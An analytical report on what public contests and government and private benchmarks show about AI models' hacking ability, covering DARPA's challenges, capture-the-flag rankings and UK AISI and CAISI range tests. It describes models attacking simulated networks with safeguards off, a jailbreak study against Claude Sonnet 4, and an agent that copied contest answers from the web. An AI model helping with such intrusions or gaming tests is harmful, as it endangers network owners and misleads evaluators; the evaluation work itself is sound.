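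The American government looks unlikely to have much better AI models than companies do. In August 2026 the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference that "we want access to all the models", according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. An agency with a much better model of its own would have less need for commercial ones. The NSA would still have some need for them, because it helps run the government's classified benchmarking and would want to study models that enemies might use. Kosiba didn't say which models the agency already had, or whether any company had given it an unreleased one.

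The NSA's experience with Anthropic is stronger evidence, because it shows what the agency relied on. The NSA was experimenting with versions of Mythos to test the defences of American military networks and see how well the model could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. Parts of the agency then lost access to Mythos 5 during the export-control dispute between Anthropic and the administration. An agency with an equal or better system of its own would have had little reason to run such experiments on a company's product.

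Cost also makes a secret model less likely. Ellis needed little more than time to think, while a leading AI model needs enormous data centres, which are expensive and hard to hide. An agency could still discover a cheap way to make an existing model better at hacking, and that discovery could stay secret as easily as Ellis's did.

AI companies can be ahead of the public too. Anthropic withheld its first Mythos model from general release because of its hacking ability. An agency that gets such a model early shares the company's lead for as long as the company withholds it. Under the June 2026 order, the government's head start over other outside partners is 30 days at most. These leads last weeks or months, far less time than IBM's.

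A lead in operations could be much larger. Suppose a model can break into a certain kind of network on its own one time in ten and, once inside, completes the attack half the time, for an overall success rate of 5 percent. If an agency gives the model a private exploit that gets it in nine times out of ten, the success rate rises to 45 percent. A test without the exploit would underestimate the agency's success rate by a factor of nine.

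Knowledge of the target can help in the same way. An agency that has watched a network for years may know about an old server that everyone else has forgotten, much as Flame's makers knew about the licensing service. The agency can also build a scaffold for one kind of target and keep improving it. This could make a large difference, since better preparation alone more than doubled a model's score in Petrov and Volkov's examples.

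Agencies may also get versions of a model without the safeguards that stop ordinary customers from using it to attack, but they don't always get them on request. Anthropic refused to relax some of its limits on military use, and the Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk, although the NSA obtained exceptions. People outside agencies can get a similar advantage by downloading an open-weight model and modifying it. They can also get private exploits. Ablon and Bogart conclude that any serious attacker can get an affordable zero-day for almost any target.

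Military contracts and budgets can show what tools a government is trying to acquire, but they are poor evidence of how well those tools work. Although the Pentagon contracted for Mayhem, the winner of DARPA's 2016 contest, such tools were still not in wide use by 2021. A budget line for "AI in cyber operations" could pay for an agent that breaks into networks or for an assistant that summarises reports. Public records may also omit classified spending.

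Published purchasing policy is consistent with the government depending on companies for its models. A June 2026 directive required defence and intelligence agencies to make the most advanced models available to their staff without delay, and encouraged them to use several suppliers. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models reached federal customers through an approved government service in August, a month after their public release, although other agencies may have had them earlier by another route.

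This evidence concerns the United States. A foreign agency that cannot buy the leading American models may have to start from a weaker one, and Kimi K3's results suggest that the gap in building exploits was still wide in July 2026. The agency could partly compensate with private exploits and years of work on a particular target, which published tests of its country's models would not reveal.

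## What do hacking contests with published results show?

DARPA has run two public contests, one ending in 2016 and the other in 2025, for programs that find and repair software flaws without human help. AI agents have also begun to compete with people in ordinary capture-the-flag contests. The organisers published enough about these events for outsiders to work out what the best entrants could do by a given date, and to catch several misleading figures.

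### The Cyber Grand Challenge

In August 2016, DARPA held a contest in Las Vegas where seven cyber reasoning systems, each running on its own rack of computers, competed for nearly ten hours without human guidance. Shapira (2026), in *From mayhem to multi-agent hackers*, explains that the target programs were new to every system. The programs ran on DECREE, a simplified operating system that DARPA had built for the contest.

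Each system had to find flaws in the programs, use those flaws to attack its rivals, and repair its own programs. DARPA scored every round on security and on whether the software still worked, so a system couldn't win by disabling everything that looked suspicious.

Mayhem, built by the company ForAllSecure, won the $2 million first prize. It then entered the capture-the-flag final at DEF CON, a large hacking conference, against 14 human teams. It led some of them early on but finished behind all 14. The best publicly known machine of 2016 could therefore keep up with the world's top human teams only for a while. Because Mayhem faced only top teams, the result doesn't show how it compared with an average professional.

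### How the AI Cyber Challenge worked

In DARPA's second contest, which ran from 2023 to 2025, 42 teams competed to find and repair flaws in real software, and seven reached the final. The organisers planted flaws in copies of open-source programs such as curl, which transfers data over networks.

According to Zhang and colleagues, the organisers of the final sent each challenge to all the systems at once. A system had 12 hours to search an entire program in a "full scan" and six hours to search a recent change to one in a "delta scan". The organisers also supplied harnesses, small programs that feed input into a particular part of the software, so the systems didn't have to find where an attacker's input could enter.

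A system claimed a flaw by submitting an input that triggered it, called a proof of vulnerability, and claimed a repair by submitting a patch. The organisers checked that the patched program could still be built and passed its functional tests. They also ran every proof any team had submitted for that flaw, plus their own, to see whether the patch stopped them all.

A proof earned up to two points and a patch up to six, and both values fell steadily to half by the deadline. Systems could earn fewer points by judging whether an automated bug report was correct. They got a bonus for linking a proof, a patch and a report about the same flaw, and lost points if the link was wrong.

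The organisers also discouraged guessing. If *r* is the share of a team's submissions on a challenge that were accurate, they multiplied the team's score on that challenge by:

1 − (1 − *r*)^4

A team with 90 percent accuracy lost almost none of its score. A team with 50 percent accuracy lost about 6 percent, and one with 40 percent accuracy lost about 13 percent.

DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) reached its second version on 6 June, two months before the agency announced the winners, so outsiders can compare the results with rules published beforehand. DARPA (2024) also required finalists to release their systems' code to collect their prizes, which later let researchers investigate why some systems had failed.

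### 54 out of how many?

DARPA later corrected the number of planted flaws from 70 to 63, but the totals of 54 flaws found and 43 patches did not change. The original figures are in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge*, programme manager Carney's slides from the award ceremony.

| Round | Planted flaws | Found | Patched | Patched, as a share of those found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
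| Semifinal, August 2024 | 59 | 22 (37%) | 15 (25%) | 68% |
| Final, as first announced | 70 | 54 (77%) | 43 (61%) | 80% |
| Final, as corrected | 63 | 54 (86%) | 43 (68%) | 80% |

DARPA says only that the competition's administrator settled on 63 "upon further review". ARPA-H, the health research agency that co-sponsored the contest, makes the same correction in *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care* and also gives no reason.

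Zhang and colleagues' paper suggests a reason for the correction. They count 48 challenges based on 24 software projects, leaving out five challenges that came without harnesses and that the organisers didn't score. Carney's slides list 53 challenges and 28 projects. The five omitted challenges account for both differences, because four of them added a project each and the fifth used one already in the count. The original 70 flaws therefore probably included seven in those unscored challenges. Neither DARPA nor Zhang and colleagues confirm this, but if it is right, the correction was fair, because no system could have scored on those seven.

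Without the published counts, the rise from 77 to 86 percent might have looked like an improvement in the systems. The old total of 70 still appeared in DARPA's *AIxCC* (2025), a podcast from 22 September, and in Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*, a news report from the conference.

DARPA's corrected announcement mistakenly says the systems patched 68 percent "of the vulnerabilities identified". They patched 68 percent of all 63 planted flaws. They identified 54 of those flaws and patched 43, which is 80 percent of the ones they identified.

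This affects the comparison with the semifinal. The share of planted flaws patched rose from 25 to 68 percent, which looks like a large advance in repairing software. But a system normally has to find a flaw before it can patch it, so the rate can be split in two:

share patched = share found × share of those found that were patched

In the semifinal, teams found 37% of the flaws and patched 68% of those, so they patched 25% of all the flaws. In the final, they found 86% and patched 80% of those, or about 68% of all the flaws. The share found more than doubled, while the share of found flaws that were patched rose by only about a sixth, so most of the apparent progress in patching came from finding more flaws.

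The two rounds were also different tests. The semifinal used five projects and a tightly restricted computing environment, and a team could submit a patch only for a flaw its own system had proved. The organisers relaxed these conditions for the final. Better systems, newer models, looser rules and easier flaws could all have helped to improve the results, and the totals don't show how much each one helped. However, the increase is more impressive because about 40 systems produced the semifinal's total and only seven produced the final's.

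### What $152 paid for

Carney's slides define DARPA's figure of $152 as the cost per successful task, which could be a proof, a patch, a judgement on a bug report or a set of linked submissions. Infosecurity Magazine called it the cost "per fix", though a patch was only one kind of task.

According to the slides, total spending on computing and language models was $359,000. Dividing that by the $152 average gives about 2,360 successes, far more than the number of distinct flaws the systems found and patched. Zhang and colleagues report that the teams submitted 2,519 proofs and that one system produced more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw, so the average seems to include many duplicates.

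Dividing the whole $359,000 among the 43 planted flaws that the systems patched gives about $8,300 per flaw. This overstates the cost of one repair, because several teams often patched the same flaw and the money also paid for other work. Figures for individual teams are more useful. Zhang and colleagues' data imply that the company Theori spent about $1,600 for each patch that the organisers accepted, and the winner, Team Atlanta, about $3,300. None of these figures includes the two years the teams spent building their systems.

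### What decided the ranking

Team Atlanta, a group from several universities and Samsung Research, won with 392.8 points. The security company Trail of Bits scored 219.4 and Theori 210.7. Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the gap to reliability, so Team Atlanta's system was not necessarily almost twice as good at finding and repairing flaws.

The organisers released the challenges in seven phases. The systems of Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive at first, but Trail of Bits' system showed no activity after the third phase and Theori's showed none after the fourth. Another team's system was good at proving flaws but earned few points for patches because the software that submitted them had a bug. Theori would have come second if it had not lost 16.3 points for inaccurate submissions. Team Atlanta wrote that a long contest in real time had required "extreme engineering reliability".

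Zhang and colleagues tested how hard the planted flaws were to find by using ordinary fuzzing, a technique older than language models in which a program feeds software varied inputs until something breaks. Fuzzing found 34 of the 63 flaws. The organisers had deliberately made many of these easy to find so they could test whether systems could patch them. The 86 percent success rate therefore depends partly on how many easy flaws the organisers included.

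The contest systems found 22 of the 29 flaws that fuzzing missed. Zhang and colleagues credit this mainly to language models, which could read the code and work out what an input had to look like. Some flaws were reachable only through a correctly structured PDF file or compressed data. These 22 finds are better evidence of what AI added than all 54 finds. The comparison somewhat favored fuzzing, because the researchers ran it on the harnesses that could reach a flaw, while the contest systems had to divide their effort among all of them.

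Some of the 43 patches may also have been wrong, because "patched" means only that a repair passed the organisers' tests. Zhang and colleagues gave two simpler AI agents the proofs for all the planted flaws and asked for patches. Of the patches that passed every automatic check, human reviewers rejected 38 percent of one agent's and 46 percent of the other's. Some of the rejected patches stopped the crash without removing its cause, and others changed what the program did. The contest systems mostly had lower error rates, but the contest did not include such a review.

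Members of the winning team and other teams co-wrote the paper with staff of the company that helped run the contest. They had unusually good access to the data, but also some stake in how the event looks. They do report Team Atlanta's own failures, including a set of Java challenges on which its system did not run at all. Other researchers can check much of the analysis because the finalists' code is public.

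### Real flaws and the bonus round

The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18, and Zhang and colleagues list 25. In *Hack to the Future*, Woeste of the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund, which handled the reports to the software's maintainers, writes that engineers reproduced 27. The sources do not explain why the counts differ, although later checking may have added some flaws to the original count.

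On DARPA's podcast, an official called the 18 flaws "zero days", a term that suggests ways of breaking into a system. Most of the flaws on Zhang and colleagues' list look much less serious. Of the 15 in Java programs, 14 made the program run out of memory or of stack space, the memory that tracks its current tasks. An attacker might use such a flaw to crash a service, which is much less serious than taking control of it. Two of the ten flaws in C programs were buffer overflows, in which a program reads or writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data. Attackers can sometimes use these to take control of a machine.

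Woeste adds that some of the 27 were not security problems by the maintainers' standards. Apache POI's maintainers, for example, already warn users to expect errors of any type when the software processes documents. Other flaws had been fixed before the engineers got to them, and an existing testing service had already found one.

After the final, DARPA offered the seven teams another $1.4 million for finding and fixing flaws in important real software. Cybersecurity Dive reports that by the end of this bonus round in March 2026, the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Linux, Android and the database software SQLite. DARPA paid out $830,000, exactly $10,000 per flaw, although the article gives $10,000 as the maximum per project. Several teams may have collected money for the same project, or the 83 may be the number of payments rather than flaws.

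The bonus round is better evidence than the final about natural flaws in widely used software. But the total of 83 can't be turned into a success rate, because the article doesn't report how many projects the teams searched without finding anything. It also doesn't report how much computing they used or how much people helped. According to the article, the teams had to modify their systems to find real flaws, accept a wider range of inputs and write reports that people could read, so the 83 finds don't show what the systems from the final could have done unchanged.

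Woeste gives more informative figures for two teams' later work. One team reported 62 flaws in 26 projects, and maintainers had confirmed 43 and patched 36. Team Atlanta found 25 flaws in 16 projects, and maintainers had fixed nine and confirmed eight more. In both cases, people outside the team had confirmed a little over two thirds of the reported flaws. The rest may be mistakes, or the maintainers may not have looked at them yet.

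### AI agents against human teams

Capture-the-flag contests let outsiders compare AI directly with people. Shapira, who plays in these contests and writes for the software company Jamf, collects rankings from several of them. *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes NeuroGrid, a large contest from November 2025. *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives NeuroGrid's top scores.

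| Contest | Field | Best AI result | Who did the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI vs. Humans, March 2025 | 403 teams registered, 158 solved something | 20th, with 19 of 20 challenges | AI agents on their own |
| Cyber Apocalypse, March 2025 | 8,129 teams registered, 3,994 solved something | 859th, with 20 of 62 challenges | The same agents |
| NeuroGrid, November 2025 | 1,337 human teams and 156 AI teams registered | 32 of 36 challenges; the best human team solved all 36 | AI agents with people overseeing them |
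| BSidesSF, 2026 | 688 teams | First, with all 52 challenges, but level on points with 15 other teams | Several AI models working in parallel |

Petrov and Volkov's research group, Palisade Research, ran the AI side of the first two contests. Twentieth place is in the top 5 percent of the 403 registered teams, but only in the top 13 percent of the 158 that solved at least one challenge. The other 245 teams solved nothing, and some of them may never have tried. Anthropic reports that its model Claude came 30th in the same contest in a field of 161 teams, which is in the top 19 percent. Among all 403 registered teams, the same rank would be in the top 8 percent.

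Four of the seven agents solved 19 of the 20 challenges, so the contest was too easy to separate them by ability. According to The Decoder, one entrant spent about 500 hours building a custom system, while another spent 17 hours improving the instructions for existing models. They finished 20th and 33rd, respectively. Most of the challenges involved breaking codes or working out what compiled programs do, which the agents could do on their own machines.

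The same agents did much worse in Cyber Apocalypse, where many challenges required contact with outside machines. The best agent still placed in the top 11 percent of registered teams, but the others solved between two and five challenges. Claude's results in other contests that spring were also uneven. It came sixth of nine in a college network-defense contest and solved nothing at PlaidCTF, a difficult contest in April 2025. An AI system's rank in one contest is therefore a poor predictor of how it will do in another.

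People supervised the AI agents in NeuroGrid, so its results measure the combined performance of both. Of the teams that attempted at least one challenge, about 73 percent of those with AI solved something, compared with 46 percent of those without. Teams with AI solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of human-only teams overall, but at 1.69 times the rate among the top 5 percent. Three challenges went unsolved by every team with AI. The best teams with AI were several times faster than the best human-only teams, but among all teams that solved something, those with AI were slightly slower on average.

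Help Net Security says the contest may have produced the largest "controlled" dataset of its kind. However, nobody assigned teams at random to use AI. A team that set up an agent was probably more committed than a typical team, so some of the 3.2-fold advantage may have come from the people. The top 5 percent of human-only teams were presumably committed too, so 1.69 is the better estimate of what AI added, though strong teams may also differ in skill.

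Pogorelec also reports that 17 of the top 25 teams in the 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, a contest for companies' security teams, used AI agents. This figure has the same problem, because the agents may have lifted those teams into the top 25, or the best teams may have been the first to adopt AI.

At BSidesSF, a system built by the company Veria Labs ran several models on each challenge and shared useful findings between them. It placed first out of 688 teams, but only on the organisers' tie-break, because 16 teams had the maximum score. The result shows that an AI system could solve every challenge in a live contest by 2026, but not whether it was better than the other 15 teams or how many of them also relied on AI.

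Live contests also avoid data contamination, because their challenges are new. In CTFusion, a study Shapira describes, researchers entered AI agents in five live contests. The agents solved 6.3 percent of the new challenges on average, compared with 14.4 percent of a collection of old ones. When the researchers let one agent search the web while attempting the old challenges, they found 63 cases in which it had copied the answer from the internet.

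### DEF CON in 2026

Ten years after Mayhem's appearance, DEF CON's main contest no longer offered a clear comparison between people and machines. 이 reports in *韓 화이트해커, 데프콘 CTF 34에서 2위·3위 달성…2022년 이후 최고 성적 기록* that 686 teams entered the online qualifier in May 2026. The organisers restricted and penalised solving challenges with AI alone in the qualifier, but allowed unlimited use of AI in the August final, where 12 teams attacked one another's systems while defending their own. South Korean teams came second and third.

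The Korean coverage mentions no separate AI entrant. The ranking therefore compares teams of people who could use as much AI as they liked, and outsiders can't tell how much of any team's score came from AI. Because of the qualifier penalties, a team that relied entirely on AI may have been eliminated before the final.

A separate contest at the conference tested AI agents more directly. 서울신문's *SK쉴더스 EQST, 글로벌 AI 보안 역량 입증…데프콘34 AI CTF서 글로벌 5위* (2026) reports that about 200 teams built agents from supplied AI models, and the agents then had to choose and carry out the attacks. A team from the South Korean security company SK Shieldus came fifth. Such a contest is good for comparing scaffolds because the entrants start from the same models. But the article, which relies on the company's announcement, doesn't include the number of challenges that any agent solved, and there were no human teams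 to compare the agents with.

Some organisers have banned AI. EPFL (2026), a Swiss university, excluded language models from the ten-team final of its LakeCTF contest. This produces a human-only ranking but no comparison with AI. To make that comparison, organisers would have to give human and AI teams the same new challenges and prevent the human teams from using AI, which is hard to do online. If most contests allow AI, an AI system's high rank will be harder to interpret, because the human teams ranked below it will also be using AI.

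### What the contests leave out

DARPA's public contests have not measured how well AI can break into real systems. The Cyber Grand Challenge scored attacks, but it used simplified software and predated language models. The AI Cyber Challenge used real software but required no exploits, so its scores don't show whether a system could have used a flaw to break in. Capture-the-flag contests do require exploits, but their targets are isolated and the organisers guarantee that each has a solution.

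Planted flaws also differ from natural ones. A few of the planted flaws in the AI Cyber Challenge were backdoors that contained the word "flag". Maintainers and others have searched popular software for years without finding its remaining natural flaws, so these may be harder to find than recently planted ones. But the finalists later found flaws in Linux and SQLite, which shows that AI systems can find some natural flaws too.

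The published rankings cover only those who chose to enter. An intelligence agency has no reason to reveal a good hacking agent at a public contest, and companies with bad ones have good reason to avoid a poor published result. The average result is therefore a poor guide to how well AI systems hack in general.

The age of the results matters too. According to Carney's slides, the models that the finalists used most in 2025 included GPT-4o, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, all of which came out well before Mythos. The successes still set a minimum for what AI can do, but the failures are less useful now. For example, Claude's failure to solve anything at PlaidCTF in April 2025 is almost no evidence of how a model released in late 2026 would do there.

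## What do published tests of AI models show?

A contest shows what its entrants could do on one occasion, and the result soon goes out of date. Government institutes give the same tests to successive new models, so their results are better for comparing models and tracking progress. But the targets in these tests are practice systems, and hardly any have had anyone defending them.

### The Kimi K3 assessment

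Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment a week later and updated it on 12 August. They called the results preliminary because the model's hosting setup limited them to some of their tests.

The Last Ones is a cyber range that UK AISI built to imitate a company network. It has about 20 machines in four subnetworks, and a complete attack takes 32 steps. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, and each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens.

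Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the attack on average over ten attempts, while the most capable American models averaged step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack once, so its other nine attempts must have reached about step 15 on average. The most capable American models completed it in six or seven attempts out of ten.

Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. The 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate is about 0.3 to 45 percent after one success in ten, and about 26 to 88 percent after six. The average step reached is a steadier measure, but the steps may not be equally hard. A model that lacks one skill may get stuck at the same step every time, even if it could manage most of the later ones.

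The other test was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. Each of its 41 tasks involves a vulnerability in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the programs in web pages. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. The benchmark therefore measures how well a model exploits a known flaw, not whether it can find a new one.

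ExploitBench tracks 16 milestones, ranging from crashing the program to running any code the attacker chooses. CAISI reports the share of available milestones that a model reaches across all the tasks. Kimi K3 reached 32 percent but never managed to run code of its choice, which the most capable models did on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

The American models ran without their system-level safeguards, such as separate programs that screen for dangerous requests, and Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. The scores therefore compare what the models can do, not how much help an ordinary customer can get from them. A criminal might get more help from Kimi K3 than from the public version of a stronger American model, but a government agency with unrestricted access to the stronger model would get its full benefit.

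### Many tasks on one scale

CAISI also combines results from several benchmarks into one scale of hacking ability, using a method from exam statistics called item response theory. The method gives every model an ability and every task a difficulty, and chooses the numbers that best fit the record of which models solved which tasks. A model's chance of solving a task depends only on the gap between the two:

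odds of success = 10^((model's ability − task's difficulty) ÷ 400)

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of solving it, or odds of 1 to 1. A model 400 points stronger has odds of 10 to 1, or a 91 percent chance, and one 800 points stronger has odds of 100 to 1, or a 99 percent chance. Chess ratings use the same scale. CAISI can use it to compare models that took different tests because it accounts for each task's difficulty.

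Kimi K3's place on the scale is less certain than other models' because it depends on ExploitBench alone. If a model solves 13 of 41 equally hard tasks, the 95 percent confidence interval for its ability is about 240 points wide. With ten times as many tasks and the same success rate, it would be about 70 points wide. All 41 ExploitBench tasks also concern one piece of software, so even with more tasks of the same kind, a model that is unusually good at browser exploits would look like a better all-round hacker than it is.

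Models with similar scores on one test can also have very different scores on another. In CAISI's tests, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 38 percent on ExploitBench and GPT-5.5 scored 41 percent. On a set of difficult capture-the-flag problems, Opus 4.8 scored 48 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 71 percent.

### GLM-5.2 and the lag of open models

In June 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download. Z.ai published coding scores but no hacking scores. CAISI ran the model on its own servers and measured how well it could hack.

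GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent on ExploitBench and 39 percent on the capture-the-flag problems, compared with 57 and 66 percent for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about as capable at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. GLM-5.2's safeguards depended heavily on a request's wording. The model refused most openly malicious requests in one set, but refused nothing in ten ExploitBench tasks.

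The Kimi K3 assessment gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24 percent on ExploitBench, up from 21 percent in the first report. The first report's standard error was 0.9 points, so the difference is probably not due to chance and may come from a change in the test setup. Kimi K3 is clearly ahead of GLM-5.2 on either figure. But a gap of two or three points between models is weak evidence that one is better, because the same model's score can move that far between reports.

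UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reaches a similar conclusion. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 again matched Opus 4.6. On the ranges, it matched only Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older than GLM-5.2. UK AISI gives the ranges less weight because it has few of them. The agreement between the two institutes is useful evidence because each ran its own tasks. However, both measure the lag between release dates, and a company may have a working model for some time before releasing it.

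### How fast the scores are rising

In April 2026, UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first completions of The Last Ones by any model. Other models soon completed it too.

| Published | Model | Complete attacks | Average step |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | None | 16 |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | – |
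| May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | – |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 17 |
| July 2026 | Leading American models | Up to 7 of 10 | 28.5 |

The figure for GPT-5.5 comes from Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. UK AISI later reported it as three of ten. The newer version of Mythos Preview also completed Cooling Tower, a test range that simulates an industrial control system, in three of ten attempts. Both versions had the same name, so a reader who sees only "Mythos Preview" in a report can't tell which version's results apply.

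UK AISI also estimates how long a task a model can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete 16-minute tasks 80 percent of the time. In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months for the leading models, or growing 2.8-fold a year. In February 2026, it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. UK AISI couldn't tell whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

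The estimate has become unreliable because the test is now nearly too easy for the models. Its longest task would take a person 12 hours, and only six would take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. UK AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare old and new models. Without the limit, success rates are too high to calculate an estimate. UK AISI has also timed human experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and estimated the times for the rest.

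The AI industry disputes that there was a jump. Chris Meserole heads the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. He told a House subcommittee in June that the new models' hacking abilities "follow a longstanding trendline" (Meserole, 2026, *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*).

Meserole relies mainly on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test. In early 2025, researchers predicted that the best score would rise from about 60 percent to 87 percent in a year. Leading models scored about 80 percent at the start of 2026, and Mythos then scored 93 percent, which he considers only slightly above the forecast. But a large improvement looks small near the top of a percentage scale. At 93 percent, the odds of solving a problem are about 13 to 1, roughly double the odds at 87 percent.

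He also cites real flaws that AI systems found: one in the database software SQLite in the summer of 2024, 15 in various programs in spring 2025, and about 20 more that summer. These are counts of successes by different teams with different tools. Without the number of programs searched or the money spent, they can't show how fast the ability grew.

Meserole and UK AISI may both be right about the skills they measured. UK AISI calculates from METR's data that the length of software tasks models can complete has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every 4.0 months with Mythos Preview included. Mythos therefore fits the programming trend fairly well, but it was far above the trend in UK AISI's hacking tasks. The hacking tasks are more direct evidence of hacking ability, even though they cover few models and include few long tasks.

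### Zero Energy

On 1 December 2026, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported results from a much harder range. Zero Energy imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security than The Last Ones, and nobody deliberately built an attack route into it. The two OpenAI models in the title solved it in every completed run, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. Completed runs would exclude any that stopped early, so the two models may not have succeeded on every attempt.

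According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) says that GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours, presumably in a single run, since the median was about three times as long.

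The models began with a connection to the network but no password. UK AISI had turned off the models' safeguards. The range had automated protection on its machines, but no person or AI responded to alerts. One set of Windows protections was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected systems without breaking into the outer machines.

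That mistake makes the result harder to interpret. Real networks contain mistakes too, and finding one that the designers missed is a large part of hacking. The test is therefore strong evidence that the models can find their own way through an unfamiliar network, but weaker evidence that they could have beaten the defences UK AISI meant to build.

UK AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling". That is a reasonable description of the models' abilities, since better scaffolds, larger budgets or human guidance could improve their performance. It doesn't mean that real companies are at least as easy to attack. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But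 he adds that the test range may be more secure than many real networks.

### Scores on private tasks

Some published scores come from tasks that outsiders can't see. The security company Irregular runs three private sets of tests. Its "atomic" challenges each test a narrow skill. CyScenarioBench tests whether a model can carry out a whole operation and recover from setbacks along the way. FrontierCyber gives the model a goal on real, current software or hardware, with no planted flaw. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares two OpenAI models on all three:

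| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic: attacking networks | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic: finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 85% | 100% |
| Atomic: evading detection | 51% | 52% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| FrontierCyber | 34 of 226 (15%) | 86 of 226 (38%) |

Much less is public about Irregular's test of Beam, a model that the company Reflection released for anyone to download. *Beam Model Technical Report* (Reflection Team, Abdulhamid and colleagues, 2026), published in November, describes the test in two short paragraphs. Beam's average success rate was between 43 and 60 percent in each category of individual tasks, and it completed none of the CyScenarioBench scenarios. Irregular concluded that Beam could give skilled attackers limited help with narrow tasks but could not carry out realistic operations alone.

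The two paragraphs omit the number of tasks Beam attempted, the number of tries at each, and the budget and tools it had. The number of attempts matters most for interpreting the result of zero successes. If Beam tried ten scenarios once each, a model that normally succeeds a quarter of the time would have about a 6 percent chance of failing them all. With ten attempts at each scenario, the same model would almost certainly have succeeded at least once.

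Readers also have to rely on Irregular's difficulty labels, which are evidently a poor guide to how hard the tasks are for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, at least below the "Elite" level. Irregular sorts FrontierCyber's challenges by predicted difficulty, but GPT-6 Astra solved 39 percent of the "Hard" challenges and only 30 percent of the "Medium" ones. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on "Hard" than on "Easy". Neither model solved any "Elite" challenges. Outsiders can see this mismatch only because Irregular published results by difficulty level.

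Published results can also be wrong because of how they were scored. Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, made 225 attempts to get harmful help from Claude Sonnet 4. An AI judge counted 40 percent of them as successes, but a researcher who read those answers found nothing harmful that anyone could use. The judge had often counted neatly structured refusals as successes. Only one person read the answers, and other automated graders put the success rate between 2 and 12 percent. FrontierCyber should be less prone to this error because its goals, such as running code on the target, can be verified.

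OpenAI (2026) classes GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability. The definition of that level refers to hardened real-world systems, but Irregular found no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". The two companies may mean different things by "hardened", or OpenAI may have relied on other tests, but outsiders can't tell without seeing the tasks.

Even so, the private scores are useful for comparing models. If Beam and GPT-6 Astra faced the same scenarios under similar conditions, their scores of zero and 59 percent show a large gap, however hard the scenarios were. Anyone can also check Reflection's account by downloading Beam and testing it on other tasks. Irregular's claim that GPT-6 Astra found new flaws in a database system, a browser and a phone will become easier to check if details come out after the flaws are fixed.

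### Are the tests too easy or too hard?

The most serious weakness of the ranges is the lack of active defenders. The Last Ones has no penalty for setting off an alarm, so a model doesn't need to avoid detection. After its April tests, UK AISI said it couldn't tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended systems, and it planned ranges with monitoring and real-time responses to attacks. Zero Energy only partly carried out that plan.

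Irregular's scores are some evidence that this omission matters. Every other average in the table rose from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, but the score for evading detection hardly changed. Success on undefended networks may therefore be growing faster than the ability to stay hidden. The evidence is weak, because there are only 22 atomic challenges across all three skills. Beam, a much weaker model, also scored at least 43 percent in every category, so the evasion tasks may not separate strong models from weak ones well.

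Many organisations have nobody watching their networks at night, or at all. An undefended test range is a reasonable stand-in for these organisations, but a bad one for a bank or a military network.

Critics can also object that The Last Ones has a planted route, so the model knows, or can guess, that a solution exists. GPT-6 Astra's success on Zero Energy and on 86 of the FrontierCyber challenges largely answers this objection, because neither test contains a deliberate route. But some of those real targets were easier than usual. For the browser exploit, Irregular had disabled the "sandbox" that normally contains an attack. With the sandbox on, an attacker would have needed a second exploit to break out of it.

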